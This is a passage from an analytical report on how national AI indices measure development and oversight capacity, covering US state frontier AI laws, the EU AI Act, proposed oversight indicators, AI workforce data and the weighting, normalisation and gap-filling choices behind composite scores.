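A national score is built as if a country had one set of rules, but in the United States the strictest rules on advanced AI come from the states. California passed the country's first law on frontier AI, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires developers to monitor risks and be transparent about them, protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws, while the federal government relies on its voluntary testing framework.

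How much credit should the United States get for these laws? The answer depends entirely on the rule:

| Scoring rule | Credit for the United States |
|---|---|
| Count only federal laws | 0 |
| Count any state law as a national law | 1 |
| Weight each state by population | About 0.2 |
| Weight each state by the leading developers based there | High, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California |

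Weighting laws by the developers they cover comes closest to what an oversight indicator should measure. California's rules apply to developers, and if the rules make a model safer, people in Texas benefit as much as people in San Francisco. Weighting by population therefore doesn't suit this kind of law.

Giving the United States full credit for state laws would still be too generous, because state officials cannot control chip exports, they have less access to intelligence than federal agencies, and Congress could override the laws. The possible fine is also small, at 0.02% of OpenAI's research computing budget for 2024. It is probably best to report state and federal rules separately, as Stanford HAI does for legislation in general.

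The European Union creates the opposite problem, because 27 countries share one AI Act. The Global Index for AI Safety does not list the Act for any member. Denmark, Hungary and Belgium therefore rank 37th, 38th and 39th of the 40 countries, behind countries without a comparable law. Denmark, however, has the highest resilience score in the Oxford Insights index.

Oxford Insights reaches a very different result but also rates EU members unequally, with governance scores ranging from 70.6 for Croatia to 94.6 for Ireland. Some difference makes sense, because national authorities have to enforce much of the EU AI Act, and some are further along than others. Spain, which scores 88.0, launched its own AI safety regulator in 2025. However, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the largest general-purpose models, so Croatia doesn't need its own team to test them.

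A sensible indicator would give every EU member the same credit for the EU AI Act and the AI Office, and score national enforcement separately. A worldwide count of AI laws should include the Act once, rather than once for each of the 27 member states. The score should also depend on which provisions are in force. Iida and colleagues note that parts of the Act took effect during 2025, but that resistance to other parts was growing by the end of the year.

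### Indicators that would measure oversight directly

A better set of indicators would start with what a regulator needs to check a company. The five below would do that without relying on a general rating of how good a government is.

| Indicator | What to record | Where data exist |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to obtain information | Whether an authority can demand test results or access to a model, and the penalty for refusing | Laws are public in most countries, but nobody has coded them for this. The Global Index on Responsible AI separates binding from non-binding frameworks in 135 countries |
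| Evaluators employed | Number of government staff who can test advanced models, and their budget | Scattered through official accounts in countries with an institute |
| Models tested before release | Share of new models above a set size that a government body tested before they came out | Partly for the United Kingdom. The American centre has stopped publishing |
| Incidents followed up | Share of known incidents that an authority investigated, and how long it took to hear of them | The OECD counts incidents by country, but not what governments did about them |
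| Disclosure of government systems | Whether agencies must publish the AI systems they use | 135 countries, in the Global Index on Responsible AI |

The first indicator would separate countries that look alike in the existing indices. The British institute would score zero, despite its strong technical record. The European Union would score better because the AI Act gives the Commission powers over the makers of large models. The United States would get at least partial credit for California's SB 53, which requires developers to be open about their risks.

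A count of evaluators would need a strict definition. If it included anyone who works on AI policy, countries with large civil services would score well even if they couldn't test any models. The count should also be compared with the workload. Ten evaluators might be enough for a country with one advanced model a year, but not for a country with 30.

Calculating the share of models tested requires a list of models that should be tested. A compute threshold could provide one, though with the problems of missing estimates described earlier. Suppose companies release ten models above the threshold in a year, and a government tests eight of them before release, or 80%. If it got access to five of those eight only because the companies agreed, the law guarantees testing of only three, or 30%. Publishing both figures would let readers see how much of a country's oversight would remain if companies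 or the US government changed their minds.

Incident follow-up is the hardest to measure fairly, because a government could raise the share of incidents it follows up by recording fewer of them. The number of incidents should therefore appear next to the share. The delay before the government hears of an incident is harder to manipulate if the developer or a journalist also publishes the date. That delay was about three months in the Australian case.

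Most countries have no data on evaluators or tested models, but a country without a testing body has tested no models, so its correct entry is zero rather than an estimate. Data collection could focus on the dozen or so places that have an institute. *Assuring AI in 2025* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025) compares what the institutes do. It was written for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that advises on AI policy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also looks at technical evaluation and emergency response, though only from public information.

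Public information is likely to be incomplete for the United States and China, where it matters most because they train nearly all of the largest models between them. An accurate table would therefore have gaps for both countries. The United States has the most large models to test, and its AI testing centre has become less open. China's safety institution is a network of organisations, and outsiders have trouble finding out what the Chinese government does with AI.

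## Measures of workforce skills

Most national data on people with AI skills come from two companies. LinkedIn, a social network for professionals, has more than 1.3 billion members, who list their own jobs and skills. Lightcast collects job advertisements from more than 51,000 websites. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) has the latest figures from both, and the Global AI Vibrancy Tool uses the same companies' data to score countries.

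### Four LinkedIn measures

LinkedIn counts members as "AI talent" if they list at least two AI engineering skills or have ever had an AI job, such as data scientist. A country's *AI talent concentration* is the share of its LinkedIn members who qualify.

*Relative AI skill penetration* compares the AI skills of people who do the same jobs in different countries. For each occupation in a country, LinkedIn identifies the 50 most characteristic skills and calculates what share of them are AI skills. If four of the 50 skills typical of a country's engineers are AI skills, the penetration among engineers is 8%. LinkedIn adds up these shares across occupations and divides the total by the sum of the global averages for the same occupations. If a country has 8% for engineers and 2% for accountants, and the global averages are 4% and 2%, its relative penetration is 10 / 6, or about 1.7.

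LinkedIn calculates the *relative AI hiring rate* from the share of its members who began a new job in a given period. It divides the share for AI talent by the share for all members and reports how much this ratio changed in a year. The measure can rise while AI hiring falls. For example, if the AI hiring rate drops by 5% and the overall rate by 15%, the ratio rises by about 12%.

*Net migration of AI skills* is the number of LinkedIn members classed as AI talent who moved to a country minus the number who left, per 10,000 LinkedIn members there. LinkedIn counts a move when a member changes the location on their profile.

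The table gives the 2025 figures from Stanford HAI. The last column is Lightcast's share of job advertisements that mention AI skills.

| Country | Skill penetration | Talent concentration | Change in relative hiring rate | Net migration per 10,000 members | AI job advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2.95 | 1.01% | +4% | −1.3 | No figure |
| United States | 2.02 | About 0.9% | +9% | 0.9 | 2.6% |
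| Germany | 1.83 | 1.15% | +8% | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| Singapore | 1.43 | 1.82% | +8% | 0.9 | 4.7% |
| Israel | 1.38 | 2.10% | +6% | −1.0 | No figure |
| Luxembourg | Outside the top 15 | 1.60% | +16% | 7.8 | 3.4% |
| Mainland China | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |

India ranks first on AI skill penetration and Israel ranks first on AI talent concentration, but neither is in the top nine on the other measure. Indian engineers and analysts list AI skills far more often than people in the same jobs elsewhere, though these jobs are probably less common among LinkedIn members in India than among those in Israel.

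The migration figures are the least reliable. Stanford HAI's two charts for 2025 differ, with Luxembourg first in both but at 7.8 in one and 5.2 in the other.

LinkedIn's definition of AI talent is also loose. "AI productivity" and "AI strategy" were among the fastest-growing AI engineering skills in the United States in 2025, so a manager who lists both counts the same as someone who trains large models. Members choose which skills to list, and as employers pay more for AI skills, they have more reason to list the ones they already had.

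### Missing countries and small countries

LinkedIn's country sample leaves out mainland China and Japan, and membership varies a lot among the countries it covers. Suppose two countries each have 10 million workers. In one, 1 million professionals use LinkedIn and 10,000 of them are AI talent, a concentration of 1%. In the other, 8 million use it and 40,000 are AI talent, a concentration of 0.5%. The first country scores twice as high with a quarter as many AI workers.

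Ratios can also make very small countries look like major powers. The Economic Competitiveness sub-index in Stanford's tool combines investment, talent and jobs. In the 2024 edition, which scored countries for 2023, the United States had 59.27, China 27.09 and Luxembourg 26.25. Fattorini and colleagues (2024) explain that Luxembourg was in the top three for the AI hiring rate, talent concentration and net migration, all of which are rates.

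Even if everyone in Luxembourg used LinkedIn, a concentration of 1.6% would mean about 11,000 people with AI skills. India would have as many with 1.1 million LinkedIn members. An employer choosing where to open a small office may care about concentration, but a company that wants to train a large model needs enough specialists in total. Per-capita rankings favour small countries in the same way.

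China's score in that comparison may also be partly a guess, because the tool replaces a country's missing data for an indicator with the median of the other countries. If LinkedIn had no Chinese figures for 2023 either, China received median scores for hiring, concentration and migration, regardless of its actual workforce.

### Job advertisements and graduates

Lightcast counts an advertisement as an AI job if it mentions at least one of more than 300 skills. The list includes PyTorch, a software library for building models, but also ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and "interactive kiosk". An advertisement for an office assistant who can use Copilot therefore counts as much as one for a researcher.

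The share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills is better evidence of how widely employers want those skills than of who can build advanced models. This helps to explain why France, with 1.0%, is far behind Chile, with 2.4%, even though French developers had trained models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 and Chilean developers had not. The share also measures demand, so a country can score well because its employers cannot find the people they need.

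Graduate numbers measure the supply of skilled workers, but the international data have large gaps. In the OECD's 2023 figures, the United States had the most new bachelor's graduates in information and communication technology, with 122,814, followed by Brazil with 80,316. The figures leave out China, India and all of Africa. Fattorini and colleagues (2024) tried to fill such gaps by writing to national statistical offices, but some had incomplete data and others never replied. Their tool instead counts AI degree programmes taught in English, so a new programme taught in Chinese adds nothing to China's score.

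Many graduates leave the country where they studied. In 2024, 67% of the people who earned AI software master's degrees in the United States were not US residents. Graduate counts are also slow to reflect change. Enrolment in computer science at American four-year universities fell by 11% between 2024 and 2025, but the number of graduates can keep rising for now because students entering in 2025 would not graduate for several years.

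### Where researchers work

Counting people who have published papers, released models or filed patents avoids relying on self-reported skills. Zeki, a data company, does this for Stanford HAI. In 2025 it identified 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in the United Kingdom. Switzerland has the highest rate, with 110 per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States.

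India ranks second on Zeki's list, but the list does not cover China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country. The Indians on the list are also less likely to have a PhD (19%) than the Americans (42%) or the British (51%).

Zeki's total for South Korea looks too low. South Korea's 2024 rate of 14.3 AI patents per 100,000 people equals roughly 7,400 patents in one year, but Zeki lists only 5,960 Korean authors and inventors. One person can hold several patents, but Zeki is probably missing some people.

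Zeki also tracks moves between countries. Its 12-month average of net arrivals in the United States fell from a peak of 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, which was still the highest of the 21 countries covered. India had the largest net loss. The US decline matters because American AI depends heavily on people from abroad.

Zeki's data show Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore all losing people in 2025, while LinkedIn's show all four gaining them. Both could be right, since Singapore, for example, might attract engineers while losing a few researchers. But if an index publisher had to use only one source, that choice would determine whether Singapore's score goes up or down.

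### The IMF AI Preparedness Index

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index scores countries from 0 to 1. It averages four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Puerta Pereira lists 11 indicators under human capital and labour market policies, in two groups:

- Education and digital skills covers schooling and literacy, public spending on education, the skills of graduates, digital skills in the workforce, the share of graduates with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and the share of those graduates who are women.
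- Labour market flexibility and policies covers how freely firms set wages, how closely pay follows productivity, how easily workers move within the country, programmes for retraining and job matching, and the share of people with social protection.

None of the 11 indicators is specific to AI, and some can mislead even about general skills. For example, a country where 5% of young people graduate and 40% of those graduates study STEM subjects scores higher on the IMF's indicator than one where 50% graduate and 25% of those study STEM. Yet only 2% of young people in the first country have a STEM degree, compared with 12.5% in the second.

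The index is more useful as a measure of how well workers could adjust to AI. If AI took over most of a country's bookkeeping, these indicators would give some idea of whether the bookkeepers could retrain, find other work and get by in the meantime. In risk assessment terms, the indicators are evidence about vulnerability to job losses, not about the capacity to build or oversee AI.

### Skills inside regulators

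Whether an engineer adds to a country's capacity to develop AI or to oversee it depends on who employs them. Both kinds of work often require the same skills, so national totals cannot separate development capacity from oversight capacity. Suppose a country has 10,000 AI engineers, and 20 of them leave companies to join a regulator that already employs 20. The national total stays the same and the companies lose only a small share of their engineers, but the regulator's technical staff doubles.

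A regulator also needs people who can investigate an incident or defend a decision in court. Measures of AI talent leave these people out unless they list AI skills.

Apart from scattered information on the staff of AI safety institutes, there is little data on technical skills inside regulators. The closest figures in Stanford HAI's report cover North America, and none of them isolates regulators:

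| Measure | Figure | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took government jobs, 2024 | 2%, about 9 people, up from 0.7% in 2021 | Includes government jobs that have nothing to do with regulation |
| US public administration job advertisements that ask for AI skills, 2025 | 1.7%, compared with 13.2% in the information sector | Includes agencies that only want to use AI |
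| US job advertisements that mention skills in AI ethics, governance or regulation, 2025 | 0.05%, or about 1 in 50 AI advertisements | Mixes companies with government, and counts "AI literacy" |

Governments in the two countries hired only nine of these PhD graduates in a year, while companies hired 288. The figure of nine may understate government recruitment, because governments can also hire people with industry experience or without a PhD.

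LinkedIn could provide a better measure by counting the AI talent working in government in each country, since it already sorts employers by industry and government administration is one of its categories. That count would still mix regulators with departments that build chatbots for taxpayers. A proper count of AI talent at regulators would have to come from the regulators themselves.

### AI agents and headcount

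All these measures treat each person as one unit of skilled work. That makes less sense now that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can write and test code. Suppose one country has 300 engineers without agents and another has 100 whose agents let each do the work of four. The second country can do a third more work, but a headcount would rank it far below the first.

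A fall in headcount has also become harder to interpret. By September 2025, employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 was almost 20% below its 2022 peak, while the number of older developers kept growing. If AI is replacing junior developers, the country may be able to write as much software with fewer people. The cause is uncertain, though, because Stanford HAI also cites research that found conditions in the jobs most exposed to AI were worsening from early 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Either way, companies that hire fewer juniors now, and the regulators that recruit from them, may have fewer experienced engineers in ten years.

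Agents also need chips to run on, so the amount of skilled work a country can do depends partly on its compute or its access to someone else's. A country with few engineers could rent agents from a foreign company, but that company or its government could cut off the supply.

AI agents could be very useful to regulators because they could let a small team run many more tests. But the productivity gains that Stanford HAI reports are weakest in work that takes judgement, and someone still has to decide whether a strange test result is a serious danger. Unlike a count of staff, a count of models tested would capture the extra work. It would need to record whose agents did the testing, since a regulator that relies on a developer's agent to test that developer's models is trusting the company it is supposed to check.

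## Combining indicators into one score

To combine chip counts, paper counts, governance ratings and talent figures into one score per country, an index publisher must decide how to put the indicators on a common scale, how much weight to give each, how to average them, and what to do where a country has no data. Any of these decisions can change the ranking, even if nobody disputes the data.

The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008. As Parli and colleagues summarise it, the handbook recommends a coherent theory of what the index measures, careful selection and treatment of the data, and robustness checks. Their index, Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, is a good example because their 2024 paper gives every formula and weight.

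### Stanford's three formulas

The first formula is min-max normalisation, which gives the country with the lowest value 0 and the country with the highest value 100:

indicator score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The second averages the indicators in a pillar, and the third averages the pillars:

pillar score = sum of (indicator weight × indicator score) / sum of indicator weights

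total score = sum of (pillar weight × pillar score) / sum of pillar weights

The weights run from 0 to 10. Only their ratios matter, so weights of 5 and 10 give the same result as weights of 1 and 2.

Suppose a publisher scores three invented countries on three indicators, each of which forms its own pillar:

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips (H100-equivalents) | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 10,000 |
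| AI papers | 30,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 |
| Governance rating (out of 100) | 60 | 40 | 90 |
| Chip score | 100 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Paper score | 62.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Governance score | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Total with equal weights | 67.5 | 38.0 | 33.3 |

Country B has 140,000 more chips than C, and A has 990,000 more than C, so B's chip score is 140,000 / 990,000, or 14.1%. A score of 0 means only that a country came last. C scores 0 for chips although it has 10,000, and B scores 0 for governance although its rating is 40.

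Min-max normalisation also sets exchange rates between the indicators, usually without anyone choosing them. The governance ratings span 50 points, so one rating point is worth 2 points on the common scale, the same as 19,800 H100-equivalents or 800 papers. If C's rating were 65 instead of 90, the ratings would span 25 points, and each rating point would be worth twice as many H100-equivalents.

### How Stanford chose its weights

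Four senior members of the AI Index team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the median. If they had proposed 2, 6, 8 and 10 for a pillar, its weight would be 7, the midpoint between the two middle proposals. Using the median limits the influence of any one person with unusual views, but all four worked on the same project and may have similar views.

In the 2024 version, research and development has a weight of 10, the economy 8, infrastructure 6, and policy and governance 4. Responsible AI, education and public opinion have 2 each, and diversity has 1. Research and development therefore makes up 10/35 of the total weight, or 29%.

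These weights reflect both the importance of the subject and the quality of the data. The four experts considered education and responsible AI relatively important, but gave them low weights because the data covered some countries much better than others. Three indicators, including the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills, got a weight of zero, so only 39 of the 42 indicators affect the score. Readers can't tell from a low weight alone whether the team thought the subject unimportant or the data poor.

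To find out how much one indicator counts, multiply its share of the pillar by the pillar's share of the total:

| Indicator in the 2024 version | Share of the total score |
|---|---|
| Papers and citations (four indicators) | 11.8% |
| Speed of the country's Top500 supercomputers | 4.6% |
| Whether the country has a national AI strategy | 4.4% |
| Number of AI laws passed | 4.4% |
| Internet speed | 3.7% |
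| Number of notable models | 3.7% |
| Private investment in AI | 3.6% |
| Gender balance among AI talent | 2.9% |

Having a national AI strategy counts for more than the number of notable models a country has produced, and internet speed counts for about as much as the models. The experts probably would not have chosen this order if asked to compare the indicators directly. The order arises because the policy pillar's weight is split among only three indicators, while the research and development pillar has 11 that count.

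The strategy indicator is either yes or no, so a country with a strategy gets 4.4 points more than one without. That is almost half the 9.1-point gap between the United Kingdom, third in the ranking for 2023, and Singapore, tenth. The United Kingdom had the most mentions of AI in parliamentary proceedings, which were worth 2.6 of its 27.2 points.

The score mostly measures development capacity, because research and development, the economy and infrastructure make up 69% of it. Policy and governance, together with responsible AI, make up 17%, so a country that scored zero on both could still reach 83 out of 100.

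Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* lets users change the weights with sliders, which is an advantage over a fixed ranking. Someone interested in oversight could set every pillar except policy and governance to zero. But the score would then depend only on strategies, the number of laws passed and the number of times politicians mentioned AI, because changing the weights can't add indicators that the tool lacks.

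Parli and colleagues also discuss ways to set weights without asking experts. Equal weights are simple, but may treat trivial and important indicators alike. Principal component analysis derives weights from how the indicators vary together across countries. It can deal with overlapping indicators, but the results are harder to interpret, and an indicator can vary a lot without being important. Regression chooses the weights that best predict some outcome. For an index of risk, that outcome would have to be a measure of harm from AI. Counts of AI incidents are one possible measure, but they partly reflect how hard each country looks for incidents.

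### Testing the weights

Since no set of weights is clearly correct, a publisher should show how the ranking changes under different weights. In the example, if governance counts for half of the score and chips and papers for a quarter each, the totals become 60.6 for A, 28.5 for B and 50.0 for C, so C moves above B.

B's second place is very sensitive to the weights. If chips and papers stay equally weighted, C passes B once the weight on governance rises from 33% to more than 36%. C passes A only if governance counts for more than 58%.

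A fuller test is to consider every possible combination of the three weights. If all combinations are equally likely, A comes first in 67% of them, C in 18% and B in 15%. C finishes ahead of B in 44%. A publisher could fairly say that A leads but the order of B and C depends on the reader's priorities.

The choice of weights can change a country's rank considerably. *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, from the trade publication Fierce Network, ranks 24 economies on six "layers" of the AI economy. Using the same data, it places the United States tenth with equal weights, third when AI and compute count heavily, and eleventh when physical infrastructure counts for more. The article reports these alternatives, and most publishers of rankings could do the same.

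### When one country is far ahead

Min-max normalisation works badly when one country has a much higher value than the rest. If country A had ten million H100-equivalents instead of one million, its chip score would still be 100, but B's would fall from 14.1 to 1.4. B's total would fall from 38.0 to 33.8, although nothing in B had changed.

Stanford HAI (2026) counts 50 notable American models for 2025, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean. If these counts are scaled linearly so that a country with none scores 0 and the United States scores 100, China scores 60, South Korea 10, and a country with one model 2. The difference between having no notable model and having one is probably large for a country's AI industry, but it adds only 2 points to the score.

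Many indicators like this push most countries towards the bottom of the scale. The latest Stanford scores, released in November 2025, show the result. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* reports the first five, and Ullah the rest:

| Rank | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 78.60 |
| 2 | China | 36.95 |
| 3 | India | 21.59 |
| 4 | South Korea | 17.24 |
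| 5 | United Kingdom | 16.64 |
| 6 | Singapore | 16.43 |
| 7 | Spain | 16.37 |
| 8 | United Arab Emirates | 16.06 |
| 9 | Japan | 16.04 |
| 10 | Canada | 15.56 |

Fourth and tenth place are 1.68 points apart, compared with almost 42 points between first and second, so a country's move from ninth to sixth place means little. The United Arab Emirates is ahead of Japan by 0.02 points, less than the roughly 0.07 points that one more notable model would add with the 2024 weights. Parli and colleagues warned about such small gaps in the 2024 paper and advised readers to treat ranks below the top few places more flexibly.

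The scores in this table also use a different method from the 2024 scores. AI Spectrum India reports that the 2025 release cut the number of scoring indicators from 42 to 23 and merged the education, workforce and diversity indicators into one talent pillar, leaving seven pillars. Outlook Business and Ullah still give the old figure of 42. Ullah reports that the tool still uses min-max normalisation and weighted averages. The changes also affected past years, as India's 2023 rank is fourth in the old version and seventh in the new one.

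A gap in points also means little outside its own index. For 2024, Stanford's index put China 41.65 points behind the United States, while the Chinese index that Liu describes put it 19.96 points behind. These gaps can't be compared directly because the two indices use different indicators, weights and sets of countries.

One way to reduce the effect of outliers is to take logarithms before rescaling. In the example, the base-10 logarithms of the three chip counts are 6, 5.18 and 4. B is then 58.8% of the way from C to A, so its chip score rises from 14.1 to 58.8 and its total from 38.0 to 52.9. A and C keep their totals because they are still at the ends of the scale.

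On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase adds the same amount to the score, so going from 10,000 chips to 100,000 counts as much as going from 100,000 to a million. That makes sense if each tenfold increase adds about the same amount of capability. It is less suitable for identifying where the largest training runs can take place, because a country with seven times as many chips as another can still run a training job about seven times as large.

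Another remedy is to cap extreme values. If the publisher treats any country with more than 300,000 H100-equivalents as having 300,000, B's chip score becomes 48.3 and its total 49.4. The cap spreads out the middle of the table, but it gives a country with a million H100-equivalents the same chip score as one with 300,000. That may be acceptable in a competitiveness ranking, but the extreme value is probably the most useful number in the column for assessing where dangerous models could come from.

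Even without extreme values, min-max scores depend on which other countries are in the index. Suppose a fourth country joins with 85,000 papers, and its chips and governance rating fall within the range of the other countries' values. B's paper score drops from 100 to 50, and its total from 38.0 to 21.4. C's total stays at 33.3, so C passes B even though neither country's data changed. A publisher can avoid this by using fixed endpoints, such as 0 and 100,000 papers, but must then choose them and revise them as the numbers grow.

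### Counting the same strength twice

Countries that publish many papers also tend to receive many citations. Suppose the publisher in the example adds citations as a fourth indicator, and the three countries get the same scores as they do for papers: 62.5, 100 and 0. With equal weights for all four, B's total rises from 38.0 to 53.5 and C's falls from 33.3 to 25.0. The citation scores add no information, but they raise research's share of the total score from a third to half.

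If the publisher first averages papers and citations into a research pillar and then averages the three pillars, adding research indicators does not increase the weight of research in the overall score. Stanford's pillars work this way, but adding another paper count would still take weight from the other indicators in the research and development pillar. In the 2024 version, journal papers, conference papers and their citations have 41% of the weight in that pillar, more than three times the weight of notable models.

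The infrastructure pillar has a similar overlap. Two of its indicators, the number of a country's supercomputers and their combined speed, come from the Top500 list and together make up 51% of the pillar. Another indicator, semiconductor exports, had no data for any country in 2023. When an indicator has no data, the tool distributes its weight proportionally among the others. If it does this within the pillar, the Top500 indicators made up 70% of infrastructure that year. China submits few of its new machines to the list, so the extra weight probably lowered its score.

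Large countries usually have more papers, patents, start-ups and supercomputers. An index that uses national totals therefore counts population and wealth several times, even if it puts these indicators in different pillars. Adding more indicators of the same kind would not make the index better evidence of AI capacity.

### When a high score hides a low one

Stanford's pillar and total scores are arithmetic averages, so a high score on one indicator makes up for a low score on another, which specialists call compensation. In the example, B has the worst governance of the three countries but still comes second.

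In a geometric average, a high score offsets a low one less than it does in an arithmetic average. The geometric average of two scores is the square root of their product, and that of three scores is the cube root. Suppose one country scores 90 for development capacity and 10 for oversight capacity, and another scores 50 for both. Both countries have an arithmetic average of 50, but their geometric averages are √(90 × 10) = 30 and √(50 × 50) = 50, so the country with unbalanced scores ranks lower.

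A geometric average is better than an arithmetic one if each indicator measures something essential. It therefore suits indicators of oversight, since a regulator that can't demand information from a company gains little from having excellent engineers. Chips and papers are closer to substitutes, since a country with few researchers can still build a strong AI industry by hiring from abroad. Taking the geometric average of development and oversight capacity would at least penalise a gap between them, but a single score wouldn't show which is weaker.

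Zeros make geometric averages difficult to use after min-max normalisation. One zero makes the whole product zero, and min-max normalisation guarantees a zero for some country on every indicator. In the example, both B and C would score 0 overall, even though B publishes the most papers and C has the best governance. Publishers can avoid this by starting the scale above zero, but the starting point then affects the results:

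| Method (equal weights) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average, scale 0–100 | 67.5 | 38.0 | 33.3 |
| Geometric average, scale 0–100 | 63.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric average, scale 1–100 | 63.4 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| Geometric average, scale 10–100 | 67.3 | 28.3 | 21.5 |

B's score is 2.5 times C's if the scale starts at 1, but 1.3 times if it starts at 10. The countries rank in the same order either way, though the order could change with more countries.

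Logarithms have the same weakness, because zero has no logarithm. A common solution is to add 1 to every value first. If a fourth country with no AI chips joined the example, its value would be log(1) = 0, which would become the bottom of the scale. C's chip score on the logarithmic scale would then jump from 0 to 67, two-thirds of the score of a country with a million chips, although C has only 10,000. B's score would rise from 59 to 86.

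In the Fierce Network index, switching to a geometric average left the United States in tenth place, so the choice of weights mattered much more than the type of average. This may be typical of countries with no very low scores. A geometric average penalizes countries most when they score close to zero on an important indicator.

### Filling in missing data

Few countries have data for every indicator. Publishers can drop the country, drop the indicator or estimate the missing value (imputation). Stanford's tool fills each gap with the median value among countries that have data for that year.

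The median is a cautious guess when nothing else is known about a country, but it can be badly wrong. Suppose country C doesn't report how many chips it has. Filling the gap with the median of A and B gives C 575,000 chips, more than 57 times its true number. C's chip score rises from 0 to 50, and B's falls from 14.1 to 0 because B now has the fewest chips. The totals become 67.5 for A, 33.3 for B and 50.0 for C. C gains 17 points by not reporting its chips and moves ahead of B, which did report them.

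With 36 countries, the median is less extreme than in this example, but much of the data is missing. In the 2024 version, most LinkedIn indicators covered 69% of countries for 2023. For the 11 countries without LinkedIn data, about 10% of the total score was therefore based on the median country instead of their own data.

Some of the missing values are probably zeros. The tool had supercomputer data for only 75% of countries in 2023, which leaves nine without. The Top500 is a public list, so those nine countries probably had no machine on it. If the tool then gave them the median of the other 27, a country with no listed supercomputer would have scored as well as the middle country among those that had some. Data on the number of foundation models (large models that developers adapt for many uses) covered only 42% of countries and may have the same problem. The team gave that indicator a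 low weight of 3, partly because its sources are mostly in English.

Stanford normally requires a country to have data for at least 70% of the indicators, averaged over three years. It made exceptions for Estonia, Malaysia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey because of their strategic importance, and advises caution in interpreting their scores. In 2023, Russia had data for only 55% of the indicators and Saudi Arabia for 57%. Saudi Arabia still ranked among the top ten in the tool's sub-index for policy, governance and public engagement. The countries that matter most for assessing risk may disclose the least data, so filling gaps with the median will tend to make them look ordinary.

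Publishing a range would be more honest. If C's chip count could be anything from the lowest value in the example to the highest, its total is between 33.3 and 66.7. Parli and colleagues suggest that a future version could let users test different ways to fill gaps. The range would be wide for Russia and narrow for the United States, for which the tool had 98% of the data.

### Totals or rates per person

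The Vibrancy Tool can also rank countries per capita. Luxembourg leads that ranking for 2023 with 46.84 points, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. In the ranking by totals, the United States has 70.06 points and Luxembourg is not in the top ten.

Suppose the countries in the example have 300 million people (A), 1 billion (B) and 5 million (C). Dividing chips and papers by population, but not the governance rating, gives totals of 48.6 for A, 0 for B and 86.0 for C, which moves C from last place to first. B scores zero on every indicator, although it has 15 times as many chips and nine times as many papers as C.

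Totals are a better measure than per-capita figures of the risk created by AI built in a country. Training a dangerous model takes a certain number of chips, and the number of citizens sharing those chips makes no difference to people outside the country. If half of Luxembourg's people moved away, its per-capita score would rise, but it would be no more likely to produce such a model.

Rates per person suit questions about individuals' risk. A pensioner who wants to know how likely she is to lose money to voice-cloning fraud needs the number of victims per 100,000 people, because a total would mostly reflect the size of her country. A government planning how many investigators to hire needs the total as well.

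Neither national totals nor per-capita figures suit measures of oversight. Policy and governance contributed to Luxembourg's per-capita score. If the tool divides the number of AI laws by population, one law in Luxembourg counts as much as about 500 in the United States, even though a law can cover a population of any size. The natural denominator for a regulator's staff is the number of models or companies it has to check.

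### Choices at other publishers

The IMF gives its four dimensions equal weight, but 11 of its 28 indicators fall under one dimension, human capital and labour market policies. If the indicators within a dimension count equally, each of those 11 makes up about 2.3% of the score, while the other 17 average 4.4%. Weighting dimensions equally is therefore different from weighting indicators equally, and few readers will check which method a publisher used.

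The Oxford Insights index gives its six pillars unequal weights. Equal weights would raise the United Kingdom's score from 77.8 to 80.9 and Egypt's from 59.1 to 64.0. Egypt would gain more because its best pillar, policy capacity, currently has a low weight. Australia and Serbia would still rank between them, so the order of these four countries wouldn't change.

The Global AI Index, started by Tortoise, ranks countries on implementation, innovation and investment, according to Parli and colleagues' comparison. None of these categories is specifically for governance, so government strategy and legislation can only count as part of a broader category. This fits an index for investors. Whether a country has strict and effective oversight would make little difference to its score.

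The OECD published the technical paper for its AI Index on 19 February 2026. The index groups its 28 indicators under five policy areas, which come from the OECD's recommendations to governments:

- investing in AI research and development
- fostering an inclusive ecosystem that enables AI
- shaping a governance and policy environment that enables AI and works across borders
- building human capacity and preparing for changes in the labour market
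- international cooperation for trustworthy AI

The paper explains how the OECD harmonised the data, filled gaps, and normalised, weighted and aggregated the indicators. Its structure has an advantage over Stanford's because each pillar corresponds to something governments have agreed to do. A minister can see from a low score for human capacity which commitment needs attention. But only the third pillar deals directly with rules for AI, and its wording is as much about enabling AI as controlling it. If the five pillars counted equally, a country could do nothing about governance and still score 80 out of 100.

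The OECD originally planned a broader index. *AI Index*, a page on the project's aims, describes an index based on all ten principles in the OECD's Recommendation that would measure the trustworthiness of AI and its benefit to people as well as innovation. The index was also meant to cover as many countries as possible and inform a review of the principles in 2024. The finished index came out two years later, focuses on the five recommendations for governments and covers only OECD members. The scope may be narrower partly because trustworthiness is much harder to measure than research spending. The expert group included Stanford HAI and the Joint Research Centre, which co-wrote the 2008 handbook.

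Publishers can also leave the indicators separate. EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) shows 17 indicators for the European Union and six countries, each as a percentage of a chosen reference. Compared with the United States, the EU is at 109% for individuals' use of generative AI, 79% for research papers, 16% for patents, and 5% each for AI chips per person and private investment. Averaging these five figures would give 43%, which is not close to any of them.

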